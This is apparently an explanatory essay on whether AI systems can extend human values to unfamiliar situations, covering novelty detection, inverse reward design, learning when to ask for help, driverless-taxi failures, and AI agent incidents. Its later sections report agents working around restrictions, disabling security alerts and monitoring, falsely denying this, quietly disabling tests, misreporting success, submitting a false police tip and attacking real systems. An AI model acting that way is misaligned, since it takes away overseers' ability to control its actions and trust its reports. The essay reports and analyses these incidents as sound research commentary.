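The two accounts can be reconciled. Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants of their training material and describe this as one of the most important parts of the work. The best variants generalised well, but others that showed equally correct behaviour did not. A developer who picks a training set without comparing variants should probably expect results closer to those Lindsey describes.

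### Is extending values a separate ability?

Stuart Armstrong, who has studied value splintering (when values no longer determine an answer in new settings), thinks better training material won't be enough. In 2026, Armstrong proposed a research programme on *value generalisation*, the ability to extend human values correctly to situations that neither people nor the AI have seen before. Armstrong argues that larger models and more data won't reliably produce this ability, so researchers need to build it deliberately.

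One argument is that observation can correct beliefs but not values. Scientists could drop the idea of a vital force in living things once they had better explanations. An AI might likewise find that it can predict the world without the concept of suffering, but people would still want it to prevent suffering. It would have to carry the concept into its new picture of the world, and no experiment could show whether it had done so correctly. An AI playing a boat-racing game might also discover that it scores the most points by going in circles, but it couldn't learn from the score that its designers wanted it to finish the race.

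This argument is strongest where people's values are undefined, as with attending a funeral by video. It is weaker where people have a preference but haven't expressed it, because their complaints can still correct the AI.

Armstrong's other main argument is that knowing what people would want is different from pursuing it. An AI could predict human judgements perfectly and use the predictions only to avoid getting caught. Armstrong therefore wants to make the process of extending values part of the AI's goals from the start.

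The experiments with Claude give this distinction some support. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe, which suggests that they hadn't fully adopted the character they could describe. But models that knew the constitution better also tended to commit less blackmail, so teaching them the constitution seems to have improved their behaviour.

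Armstrong also objects, more specifically, that training on written moral reasoning may teach a model to weigh considerations but not to find them. Armstrong thinks language models already weigh considerations well. But before people can do so in a new situation, they have to notice that something is unusual and pick out the concepts that matter. Armstrong thinks they do this largely without words, much as Klein's firefighters recognised danger before they could explain it.

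To illustrate this, Armstrong adapted an old story. Plato supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes responded by holding up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs one of his "fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow isn't really human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener replies that the fellow fits the definition and that it would be wrong to exclude him.

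Armstrong asked Claude Fable 5 who was right, and Claude sided with the listener who defended the fellow. It recognised the similarity to the story about Diogenes and suggested that the first listener should have looked for a plucked bird instead, but it never considered that the fellow might be a plucked bird.

This is one informal test of one model. Armstrong admits that the wording is misleading but regards that as the point, since real descriptions can also mislead, by accident or on purpose. But most people would probably also assume that a listener's "fellow" is human, and Armstrong didn't report asking anyone the question. Without human answers for comparison, the model's answer doesn't show that people have an ability it lacks.

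In the comments, one reader objected that the model had less information than Diogenes' audience. The audience could see the chicken, while the model had only a few words chosen to hide it. The reader estimated that a five-token phrase carries about 83 bits of information, far less than a glance at a picture. Armstrong agreed that a good enough system for describing scenes could solve this problem, but expects such systems to fail in other new situations and each patch to leave more failures to discover.

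Another reader thought that language models generalise worse than people but that critics exaggerate the difference. The reader agreed with Armstrong that getting better at tasks doesn't automatically make an AI better at extending values. Asked how anyone could verify that an AI's actions met its moral goals, Armstrong answered that researchers could test, and to some extent prove, that it extends values at least as well as a person would. That standard is hard to apply where people disagree.

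The dispute about scale is also hard to settle, because each new success could mean either that models are learning to generalise or that their training now covers more cases. Armstrong acknowledges that both sides can read the evidence as confirmation. Since then, GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 has made it harder to argue that language models can't cope with unfamiliar environments, though the score is weak evidence about their values. Armstrong's proposal doesn't depend on models staying weak. Armstrong thinks the work on values becomes more urgent if models become good at generalising about the world.

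Armstrong reports promising early results but has not shared the full method, partly because it could also make AI systems more capable. The objection to written reasons is easier to test. Researchers could describe the same situation twice, stating the important feature in one version and only hinting at it in the other, and compare how models and people respond. For the travel assistant, the calendar entry could be "funeral" in one version. In the other, it could be only "Saturday, family, 9 am", alongside an email in which a cousin mentions flowers and asks who will speak. An assistant that had learned exactly why funerals matter could still miss the hints in the second version and book the later flight.

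## Noticing a new situation and asking or holding back

An assistant that can't tell what "Saturday, family, 9 am" means can, instead of guessing, ask the traveller, hold a refundable seat as a safe default, or pick the booking that would be acceptable whether the event is a funeral or a lunch. But it will do this only if it notices that it is missing information.

### How novelty detectors work

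A novelty detector scores each case and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The score can be the distance between the case and the training cases, measured using the network's internal representations. It can also be the disagreement among several networks trained on the same data, since their answers should differ most where the data didn't determine the answer. The simplest score is low confidence, since a case may be novel if the classifier gives no answer a high probability.

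A lower threshold catches more new cases but raises more false alarms. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) describes this trade-off for a network of African weather stations, where dust can block a rain gauge. If the operators wait for several days of data before raising an alarm, they send technicians to working gauges less often, but a blocked gauge stays blocked longer.

Researchers often measure how well a model detects new cases by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen new case a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. In Valdenegro-Toro (2026), *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a network trained on handwritten digits reached 97% when the new cases were pictures of clothes. The network was still confident about some of the clothes and unsure about some badly written digits.

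Clothes look nothing like digits, but new cases that resemble the training data are harder to detect. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) tested detectors on a network trained to recognize 1,000 kinds of object. The best detector scored 82% on an easier set of 1,000 new kinds and 73% on a harder set. The travel assistant's problem is more like the harder set, because an email about a cancelled flight looks the same before and after United's ban.

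### Features that a detector lacks

Dietterich and Guyer think these detectors mostly respond to the absence of familiar features. In one of their networks, about ten internal features responded strongly to an object of a known kind, but only about six to an object of a new kind. The network has no feature for whatever makes the object new, so the detector relies on the weaker response to flag it.

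They compare this with a 1970 experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines. When an experimenter shook an upright rod, a kitten raised with vertical lines chased it and one raised with horizontal lines ignored it. When the rod was horizontal, the kittens did the reverse.

If the hypothesis is right, a detector should raise false alarms when something hides a familiar object. Blurring the familiar objects did reduce one detector's score from 67% to 54%, close to guessing. A detector should also miss a new object next to a familiar one, because the familiar object triggers all the usual features. An email with a standard cancellation notice and one new sentence about automated bookings could cause the same error.

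All three kinds of score have this weakness. If the network's internal lists leave out the feature that makes a case new, the distance to an old case can be close to zero. Several networks can agree because they all lack the same feature, so Dietterich and Guyer expect only modest gains from combining networks unless they learn different features. A classifier can also confidently confuse a new category with a very similar known one, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap". *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) warns that detectors limited to familiar features will consistently miss truly new ones.

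More varied training helps a system notice new situations. When Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on 80 kinds of object beyond the ten it had to recognise, its detection score rose from 76% to 89%. A language model that has read about contracts, bots and bans should therefore be more likely to notice United's rule than a system trained only on past trips.

Sometimes the data contains no sign of the problem. A blocked rain gauge reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading, so operators have to compare it with nearby gauges. Tematelewo found that existing methods for this worked well when single gauges failed but poorly when a whole cluster did, as might happen in a dust storm. New methods that checked all the readings against one another did better. Similarly, an inbox that doesn't mention a ban on AI agents doesn't show whether the airline has one, so the assistant has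 to check the airline's website.

### The SAIL-ON programme

DARPA, a research agency of the US military, set up the SAIL-ON programme to develop AI systems that can cope with novelty. Its researchers sorted novelty into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. United's ban would fall under rules.

*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated mission in which an AI agent sends a fighter jet to destroy an ammunition store guarded by missiles. The agent succeeds as long as the missiles have their usual range. When the range increases, the agent doesn't detect the change and keeps sending aircraft, which the missiles destroy.

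They distinguish this from "nuisance novelty", which is technically new but probably makes no difference, such as a missile that flies 51 km when the agent's model gives a maximum of 50 km. Their scoring also rewards holding back. A successful mission scores 1, an aborted one 0.5 and a failed one 0, so an agent should abort if its chance of success is below 50%.

In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) used the programme's eight levels of novelty to change the video game Angry Birds, in which players launch birds at pigs. They applied eight novelties to five physical situations, such as rolling and falling, making 40 types of task. Each trial began with ordinary tasks and then switched to tasks with a novelty. People did far better than the 11 AI agents. Some agents that were good at the ordinary tasks did much worse after the switch, and those that could adapt usually did so more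 slowly than people.

These agents are old, and GPT-6 Astra has since mastered the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. The Angry Birds tasks also made it easy to notice a change, because Gamage and colleagues designed them so that the old solution stopped working, and an agent only had to see that it was failing. A travel assistant may see no failure when it books a ticket, because United can send a valid confirmation and then cancel the ticket a day later.

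### Planning for every reward that fits

A system can also be cautious about its own goal. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine a designer who writes a reward for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt to reach a target. The designer forgets that the robot might come across lava, so the reward gives lava an arbitrary value or none. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through the lava.

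Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted:

1. Work out how the robot would behave in the training environment if it followed the written reward.
2. Give each possible true reward a probability, which is higher the better that behaviour does under it compared with other behaviour.
3. Draw a sample of possible rewards and choose the route with the best worst-case result across the sample.

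In their simplest approximation, a reward is a list of weights w, one for each feature of a route, and its probability is proportional to

P(w) · exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here φ describes the behaviour from step 1, for example how much of the route is on grass, and w·φ is that behaviour's score under w. P(w) is the prior probability, and β is larger if we trust the designer more. Z(w) corrects for rewards that give every route a high score. Because there was no lava in training, the weight on lava affects only the prior, so it is unidentified, like the weight on a child in a log of trips without children.

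Suppose a robot loses one point for each step. A short route takes four steps, one of them on lava, and a long route takes eight steps on dirt. Weights of −20, 0 and +20 for lava fit the training equally well. A robot that plans for their average, 0, scores the short route at −4 and the long one at −8, so it drives through the lava. A cautious robot plans for the worst case, in which the short route scores −24, so it takes the long one.

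In simulations where lava covered 5% of the map, robots that used this method drove into lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method worked even when the robot had no lava sensor and received only 50 numbers about each square. It did worse when a classifier had already labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier labelled some of the lava as target.

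Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would avoid a pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. The method also needs a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one, and the planning takes too much computation for complex environments. Worst-case planning also depends on what is assigned zero reward. If that is the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay put by default when it is very unsure.

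Researchers expected that the next step would be to ask the designer follow-up questions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines cautious planning with active learning, in which a system chooses what to ask. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes pursuing its own plan risky. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall against its best mentor shrinks towards zero, and that the agent's own plans won't cause any given event with a simple description until a mentor has caused it. Nobody can run this agent yet, because its prior covers too many possible worlds to compute.

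### Learning from someone who can be asked

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how often a system must ask for help when some mistakes can't be undone. In each round, the system sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The aim is to get through every round without a disaster, which is hard because even a 0.1% risk in each of 1,000 rounds leaves only a 37% chance of success.

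Their main assumption is that reusing the mentor's answer from a similar situation adds a risk of at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. They prove that under this assumption, a system that asks in a shrinking share of rounds can still be almost certain to cause a disaster in the worst case, even if the mentor would always avoid one. In the proof, the situations fall into many small regions, and knowing the right answer in one region doesn't help the system find the right answer in any other.

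So they also assume that the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Their algorithm keeps many candidate policies and favours those that have agreed with the mentor. It queries the mentor at random from time to time, and also whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has never chosen in a similar enough situation.

Under these assumptions, the system's extra risk compared with the mentor falls to zero as the number of rounds grows, and so does the share of rounds in which it asks. But the number of questions can grow almost as fast as the number of rounds. The upper limit on questions is roughly T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) for T rounds and situations described by n numbers. The table leaves out constants and slower-growing terms.

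| Numbers describing a situation | Questions in a million rounds | Rounds until it asks in only 10% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 4 | 464,000 | 10^18 |
| 20 | 845,000 | 10^82 |

At 500 decisions a day, a million rounds would take about five and a half years. These are worst-case upper limits, and a real system might need far fewer questions, especially if its internal representation reduces a situation to a few numbers. Still, the guarantee is little reassurance for a situation with 20 independent features.

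A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), covers systems that also have to earn a high reward and whose actions affect what happens later. In its simple example of why help is necessary, one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the system can't find out which is which without trying one. With a mentor, the system's total shortfall in reward and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

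In these models, the mentor always answers before the system acts, but the traveller can't be reached for three hours. The mentor also follows a fixed policy, so it always gives the same answer to the same input. "Take the United seat" was good advice in October, but the system can learn that this has changed only if the input includes the ban.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the system abstain. The system starts with a policy that works in familiar situations, and it uses distance to measure how unfamiliar an input is. Two negative results show how hard it is to explore enough to learn while avoiding irreversible errors.

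### What asking costs

Suppose an assistant makes 500 decisions a day and 12% of them are of a new kind, as in the invented log of a million cases. If it asks about all of them, it will ask 60 questions a day. If only one in 20 of them is value-relevant, three questions would have been enough.

If the detector also raises a false alarm for 5% of the 440 familiar cases, the assistant asks 22 more questions, for a total of 82. With the same false alarm rate, a detector that looked for value-relevant novelty instead would lead to fewer questions. If it caught all three important cases and raised a false alarm for 5% of the other 497, the assistant would ask about 28 questions.

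Suppose each question takes the user a minute, and answering each of the three important questions prevents one mistake. The last column shows how much time each prevented mistake has to save for the questions to be worth asking.

| What triggers a question | Questions a day | Minutes each prevented mistake must save |
|---|---|---|
| Any new kind, no false alarms | 60 | 20 |
| Any new kind, 5% false alarms | 82 | 27 |
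| Value-relevant novelty, 5% false alarms | 28 | 9 |
| Value-relevant novelty, no false alarms | 3 | 1 |

Preventing a missed funeral would justify asking many more than 82 questions. But people may stop reading the questions, just as members of the film website ignored nearly all its requests for a guess. If a user approves everything without reading it, the assistant has permission to act but learns nothing from the approval.

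A system designed only to avoid errors will abstain often. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) presents a family of algorithms with a setting α between 0 and 1. Over T rounds, wrong answers grow at most roughly as T^(3α) and needless abstentions at most roughly as T^(1−α). Ignoring constants, the limits for a million rounds at α = 0.2 are about 4,000 wrong answers and 63,000 needless abstentions. Reducing α to 0.1 lowers the first limit to about 60 but raises the second to about 250,000.

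The assistant could ask fewer questions by first checking whether the answer would change what it does. It could keep every set of payoffs that fits what it knows, as in inverse reward design, and ask only if they lead to different bookings. For example, it wouldn't ask about a new hotel refund policy if tonight's seat is best either way, but it would ask about a new kind of event in the calendar if tonight's seat is best under some plausible payoffs and tomorrow's is best under others. This works only for features the assistant has thought of, and no question can uncover a preference that is still undefined, such as whether attending by video counts as being there.

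### Do models know what they don't know?

Telling which questions are worth asking is a form of *metacognition*, which means monitoring and managing one's own thinking. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, argue that AI systems struggle with it in particular. They list seven ways in which a problem can be intractable, meaning that standard analysis can't solve it:

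- Incommensurable: the values in conflict have no common scale, as may be true of a friend's funeral and a sister's wedding.
- Transformative: the outcome changes what the person values, as becoming a parent can.
- Radically uncertain: nobody can list all the outcomes or give them probabilities that aren't arbitrary.
- Chaotic: small differences at the start make the result unpredictable, as with the weather a month from now.
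- Non-stationary: the process keeps changing, so nobody can learn its probabilities.
- Out of distribution: the situation is far beyond the decision-maker's experience or data.
- Computationally explosive: finding the best answer would take an infeasible amount of computing.

On their account, people deal with such problems using rules of thumb and stories about cause and effect. These often conflict or stop working, so people also need to look for missing information, choose between strategies and check whether the result makes sense. In one of their examples, a leading cardiologist consults a junior colleague who knows more about a patient's history. They suggest that an AI could similarly learn when to defer, and could lean towards inaction when an action might be harmful by one of several conflicting standards.

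Asking helps with only some items on the list. The junior colleague can supply the missing history, but nobody the assistant could ask knows next month's weather.

Johnson and colleagues rely on evidence from 2025 and earlier, such as cases where models made up answers instead of admitting ignorance. In an example from the same period, which Valdenegro-Toro reproduces, researchers showed Claude increasingly blurred versions of a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto. Claude first named the bridge, then answered "Kyoto, Japan", and then Lake Como in Italy. Its stated confidence stayed between 60% and 90% throughout and didn't show which answers were right.

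A system is *calibrated* if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Calibration tends to get worse as conditions become less like those in training. Valdenegro-Toro reports a 2019 experiment in which calibration worsened for every method tested as researchers degraded the inputs, though it worsened least when the predictions of several networks were combined. So a confidence score that is calibrated on ordinary cases may be misleading on unusual ones.

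Results from 2026 are mixed. Wu, Xue and colleagues gave models impossible requests that looked like calculations. Models that treated them as ordinary calculations had often learned the missing fact but hadn't checked it against the task. In a simulated city, models overestimated the probability of rare events. Both findings support Johnson and colleagues.

On the other hand, the best forecasting bots nearly matched the professionals on Metaculus, where the scoring heavily penalises confident mistakes. They would have done badly if they couldn't judge how uncertain their forecasts were. GPT-6 Astra also worked out the rules of unfamiliar games from the effects of its actions, which would be hard without noticing when a guess was wrong.

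Forecasting questions require a probability, and games show the player when a move fails, but the impossible requests did neither. Current models may therefore be fairly good at judging their limits when the task calls for it, but less reliable at stopping to check when someone just tells them to arrange a trip. None of these tests measured how often a model asks a question when it should.

A test of whether an assistant asks when it should would also have to count unnecessary caution, like that shown by Claude Opus 4.6 in Li, Zhang and colleagues' paired questions. An assistant that asked about everything would get a perfect score on a test that contained only cases where it should ask.

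### When waiting is risky

Holding back also has drawbacks, but waiting for an answer can lead to a better choice. Suppose the Saturday event is equally likely to be a funeral or a routine meeting. With the earlier payoffs, tonight's paid seat is worth 80 either way, while tomorrow's free seat is worth 60 for a funeral and 94 for a meeting, or 77 on average. An assistant that has to choose now should buy tonight's seat. If it can wait for the traveller's answer, it can choose tonight's seat for a funeral (80) or tomorrow's for a meeting (94), which averages 87.

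But tonight's seat may sell out in the meantime. If the probability of that is s, waiting is worth 87 − 10s, because a traveller with a funeral would then have to take the free seat and lose 20 points. Waiting is still better unless s is above 70%. On the night of a storm, when hundreds of stranded passengers are looking for seats, s could easily be higher than that.

A refundable booking would avoid the problem, if the airline sells one and the card has enough credit. Some situations have no such option. When a driverless car can't identify an object ahead, stopping is nearly always safe in an empty car park, but if it stops in a live motorway lane, the car behind may hit it. Driving on could be just as dangerous, and moving to the hard shoulder requires the car to understand the traffic around it. The car has to judge whether stopping is safe in a situation it has failed to understand.

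## Evidence from driverless cars and AI agents

Driverless taxis make choices like this on public roads every day. They and AI agents provide the two largest field tests of how well learned judgement works in unfamiliar situations.

Driverless cars and AI agents test different parts of the argument. People mostly agree that a taxi should reach its destination without hurting anyone or breaking the law, so driving shows how well a system handles new situations when people's preferences are fairly clear. An agent repairing a program or filling in a form more often has to work out what people want as well.

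### Crash rates

Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares the number of crashes they had with the number we would expect if people had driven the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
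| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Collision between vehicles at an intersection, with an injury | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end collision with an injury | 169 | 88 | 48% |

These figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo's figures come from reports that federal regulators require, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The figures for human drivers come from police records, which Waymo adjusts for the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. Waymo also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without that assumption, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

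*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, an earlier peer-reviewed journal paper by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmarks, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, did its own study, described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It counted only crashes that police would probably have recorded, which left 22% of the 736 crashes it started with. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's taxis had 64 of these crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places.

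Waymo's figures leave out freeways, where its taxis have driven few miles, and none of its cities gets much snow. The human average used for comparison includes people who were drunk or looking at their phones, so a sober, attentive driver would probably do better than that. The taxis also haven't driven far enough for a useful comparison of deaths, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death.

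Even so, the results count against a strong version of the argument. The taxis constantly meet new combinations of vehicles, people, weather and roadworks on city streets. If they often acted dangerously in these situations, they would almost certainly have more serious crashes.

Waymo says its driverless cars do well partly because its software has the experience of hundreds of human lifetimes, counting simulated driving, so situations that are rare for one driver come up regularly for the fleet. A scene that occurs once in a million miles would have come up about 271 times by June 2026. This experience is good preparation for the many kinds of scene that are rare but recur, though it doesn't help the first time something happens.

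Crash rates also miss some errors. A taxi that illegally passes a school bus or blocks a fire engine may never hit anything.

### Remote help

In some difficult or uncommon situations, the software in Waymo's taxis also contacts a remote worker for information about the car's surroundings, but keeps driving the car itself. Waymo considers this help part of the reason it has been able to expand safely.

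In February 2026, the company told US senator Ed Markey that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. With about one worker for every 43 cars, the workers can't be supervising each journey. But these numbers don't show how many crashes the workers' answers prevented. The crash rates reflect the cars' learned judgement combined with help from remote workers, and a taxi without that help might crash more often.

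### Three failures in unusual scenes

American drivers usually have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it while children were getting off. The school district in Austin, Texas, later reported at least 19 cases of Waymo taxis illegally passing its buses that school year.

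Waymo updated its software in November and issued a formal recall in December, but the district kept recording violations. The National Transportation Safety Board began an investigation in January 2026. In one case it examined, the taxi sent a query to a remote worker about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the taxi drove past.

The cars had difficulty recognising when the school bus law applied, with buses in different positions on different roads. Waymo already knew the law, so this wasn't an untrained preference. Waymo intended the update to cover stopped school buses in general, but it missed some cases. The remote worker's wrong answer also shows that the reliability of asking for help depends on the person who answers.

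In December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to much of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's taxis were already designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker first. So many requests came in at once that the answers were delayed, and taxis stood still at intersections and blocked traffic.

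Each dark light was a familiar problem, and sending a question to a worker was a sensible precaution, but so many taxis having the same problem at once was new. Suppose 70 workers each need half a minute to answer a question, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 300 taxis a minute reach a dark light and each sends a question, more than half of the questions have to wait, and the queue keeps growing. A developer who assumed that the requests were independent would badly underestimate this risk, just as the travel assistant underestimated the chance that a storm would stop all three flights.

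Waymo responded by giving the taxis information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark intersections with less hesitation. The change applies to power cuts in general, not just the one in San Francisco, but it wouldn't necessarily help if an earthquake or a flood caused hundreds of taxis to send requests about something else.

The worst of the three failures involved Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but still hit the pedestrian, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision and pulled the car over to clear the road, dragging the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet.

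Pulling over is often right after a minor side collision, so this is a good example of the error that premises 3 and 4 predict, in which a system treats a new situation as a familiar one and takes an action that would have been right in the familiar one. Again, the preference was clear, since everyone would want the taxi to stay where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed how the software responded after a crash. The change covered more than this exact sequence of events, but there was little chance to see how well it worked, because General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

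Cruise's closure is also a reason to be careful with Waymo's figures, which come from the most successful company in the field and don't show how an average driverless car would perform. The insurance institute couldn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise because it had no mileage figures.

### Two claims about driverless cars

In January 2025, Lehman and colleagues wrote that it seemed "exceedingly ambitious" to train a driving system only in the United States and then use it in the United Kingdom without further training. Human drivers manage the change when they travel, though often with discomfort. The example supported their wider argument that machine learning neglects unforeseen situations.

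Waymo's published record doesn't test the claim that novel situations are hard for AI, because all 271.3 million miles come from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. When Waymo announced its expansion to London in October 2025, it planned to start with trained specialists behind the wheel.

The British company Wayve has tried something similar in the other direction. It took a system that had learned to drive in the UK to the United States and reported that, after training on 500 hours of American driving data collected over eight weeks, the system drove as well there as in the UK. A person was ready to take over throughout. The remark still seems right about a move without retraining, but the amount of retraining needed may be quite small, since 500 hours is a little over 12 working weeks for one driver.

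Stuart Armstrong made the other claim, that fully autonomous cars don't exist, in a 2026 forum discussion. Armstrong thought the main reason was that their AI can't generalise consistently to new situations, so people still have to oversee them.

Whether this claim is true depends on what "fully autonomous" means. On engineers' scale, a Level 4 car drives itself without a human driver, but only in certain places and conditions, and a Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere a person could. Waymo's taxis are Level 4, and no Level 5 cars are on sale or carrying passengers. The claim is false if "fully autonomous" means that nobody is driving. If it means that a car can go anywhere and never needs help, the claim is true, and the use of remote workers in uncommon situations gives Armstrong's explanation some support.

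### Unintended actions by AI agents

AI agents do a wider range of tasks than driverless taxis, and their instructions leave more unsaid. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real computer systems. Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions on data and on one of its own tools. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal impact.

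In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was from a police website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the site's tip form and indicated that it might have information about a killing. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

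Anthropic trains its models on a constitution in which honesty is central, so the model had been trained against giving the police false information. It seems to have treated the form as another practice exercise and failed to apply that training. This resembles the school bus cases, where the system didn't act on a known rule.

Most of the other cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The restriction itself was a sign of what somebody wanted, so it seems more likely that Claude put finishing the task ahead of a preference it had learned than that it lacked the preference. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

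OpenAI's cases are clearer because the agents considered the relevant preference before they acted. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent had been told not to send messages while it searched old conversations. During a later repair, it treated this instruction as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. Another agent was moving a program to a new system and removed its safety monitoring so that the program would match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitoring.

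Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, so they recognised that somebody might want them kept. But they took routine instructions as permission to weaken the safeguards. The instruction not to send messages was incomplete, as many contracts are, because whoever wrote it probably never thought about security alerts. A careful employee would have assumed the alerts should stay on, or asked. The false denial is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet, though the behaviour could be a harmless kind of over-persistence.

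### Wrong about the facts or about what matters

An agent can also do harm because it is wrong about what environment it is in. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes security exercises in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet, and several models attacked real systems.

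This looks at first like an error in the probabilities in the formula for the best action. Suppose completing the exercise is worth 10 in a simulation, while the same action on a real system is worth −1,000. The action is worthwhile only if the probability that the system is real is below about 1%. An agent that believes what it was told might put that probability at 0.1% and go ahead, which would be reasonable given what it knew.

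Anthropic tested this explanation by editing the record of one exercise to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still attacked. With the payoffs above, a rise in the probability of real harm from 0.1% to even 5% should have made it stop. So the mistaken belief that it was in a simulation can't be the whole explanation. The model either gave too little weight to the harm or didn't use its own estimate when deciding what to do.

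Anthropic says the models kept to their assigned exercises and sometimes tried to stop. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, give another reason not to assume that agents behave as badly in real use as in tests. They compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference. Correctly describing the test's purpose to the agent substantially improved its results, while a wrong description made them substantially worse. An agent's behaviour can therefore change a great deal depending on what it thinks a situation is about, even when the situation stays the same.

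Agents also misbehave in real use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), the research lab Transluce examined 8,600 real sessions in which agents worked on software. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it.

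In most of these incidents, then, the agent had been trained to have the preference but either failed to apply it or put the task first. This problem differs from the one in premise 2, and training on more unusual situations might not fix it.

However, the incidents that companies report are not a fair sample of what goes wrong. A company is likely to notice when an agent breaks a known rule, such as a ban on turning off monitoring. If a travel assistant books a valid ticket that makes someone late for a funeral, nobody may record it as an incident. Errors caused by untrained preferences could therefore be common yet almost absent from these reports.

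### Longer tasks and real work

We should also weigh the incidents against how much agents can now do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

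A 27-hour software task includes many small decisions that nobody specified in advance, so a system that could only copy past cases would probably not finish it. But METR can check the result, and a model that makes a bad decision early can often discover this from a failed test and try again.

METR also gave models tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

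Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that ordinary benchmarks can overstate models' abilities because many include only tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models for the test. Epoch instead graded the work by hand, to the standard it expects of employees. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

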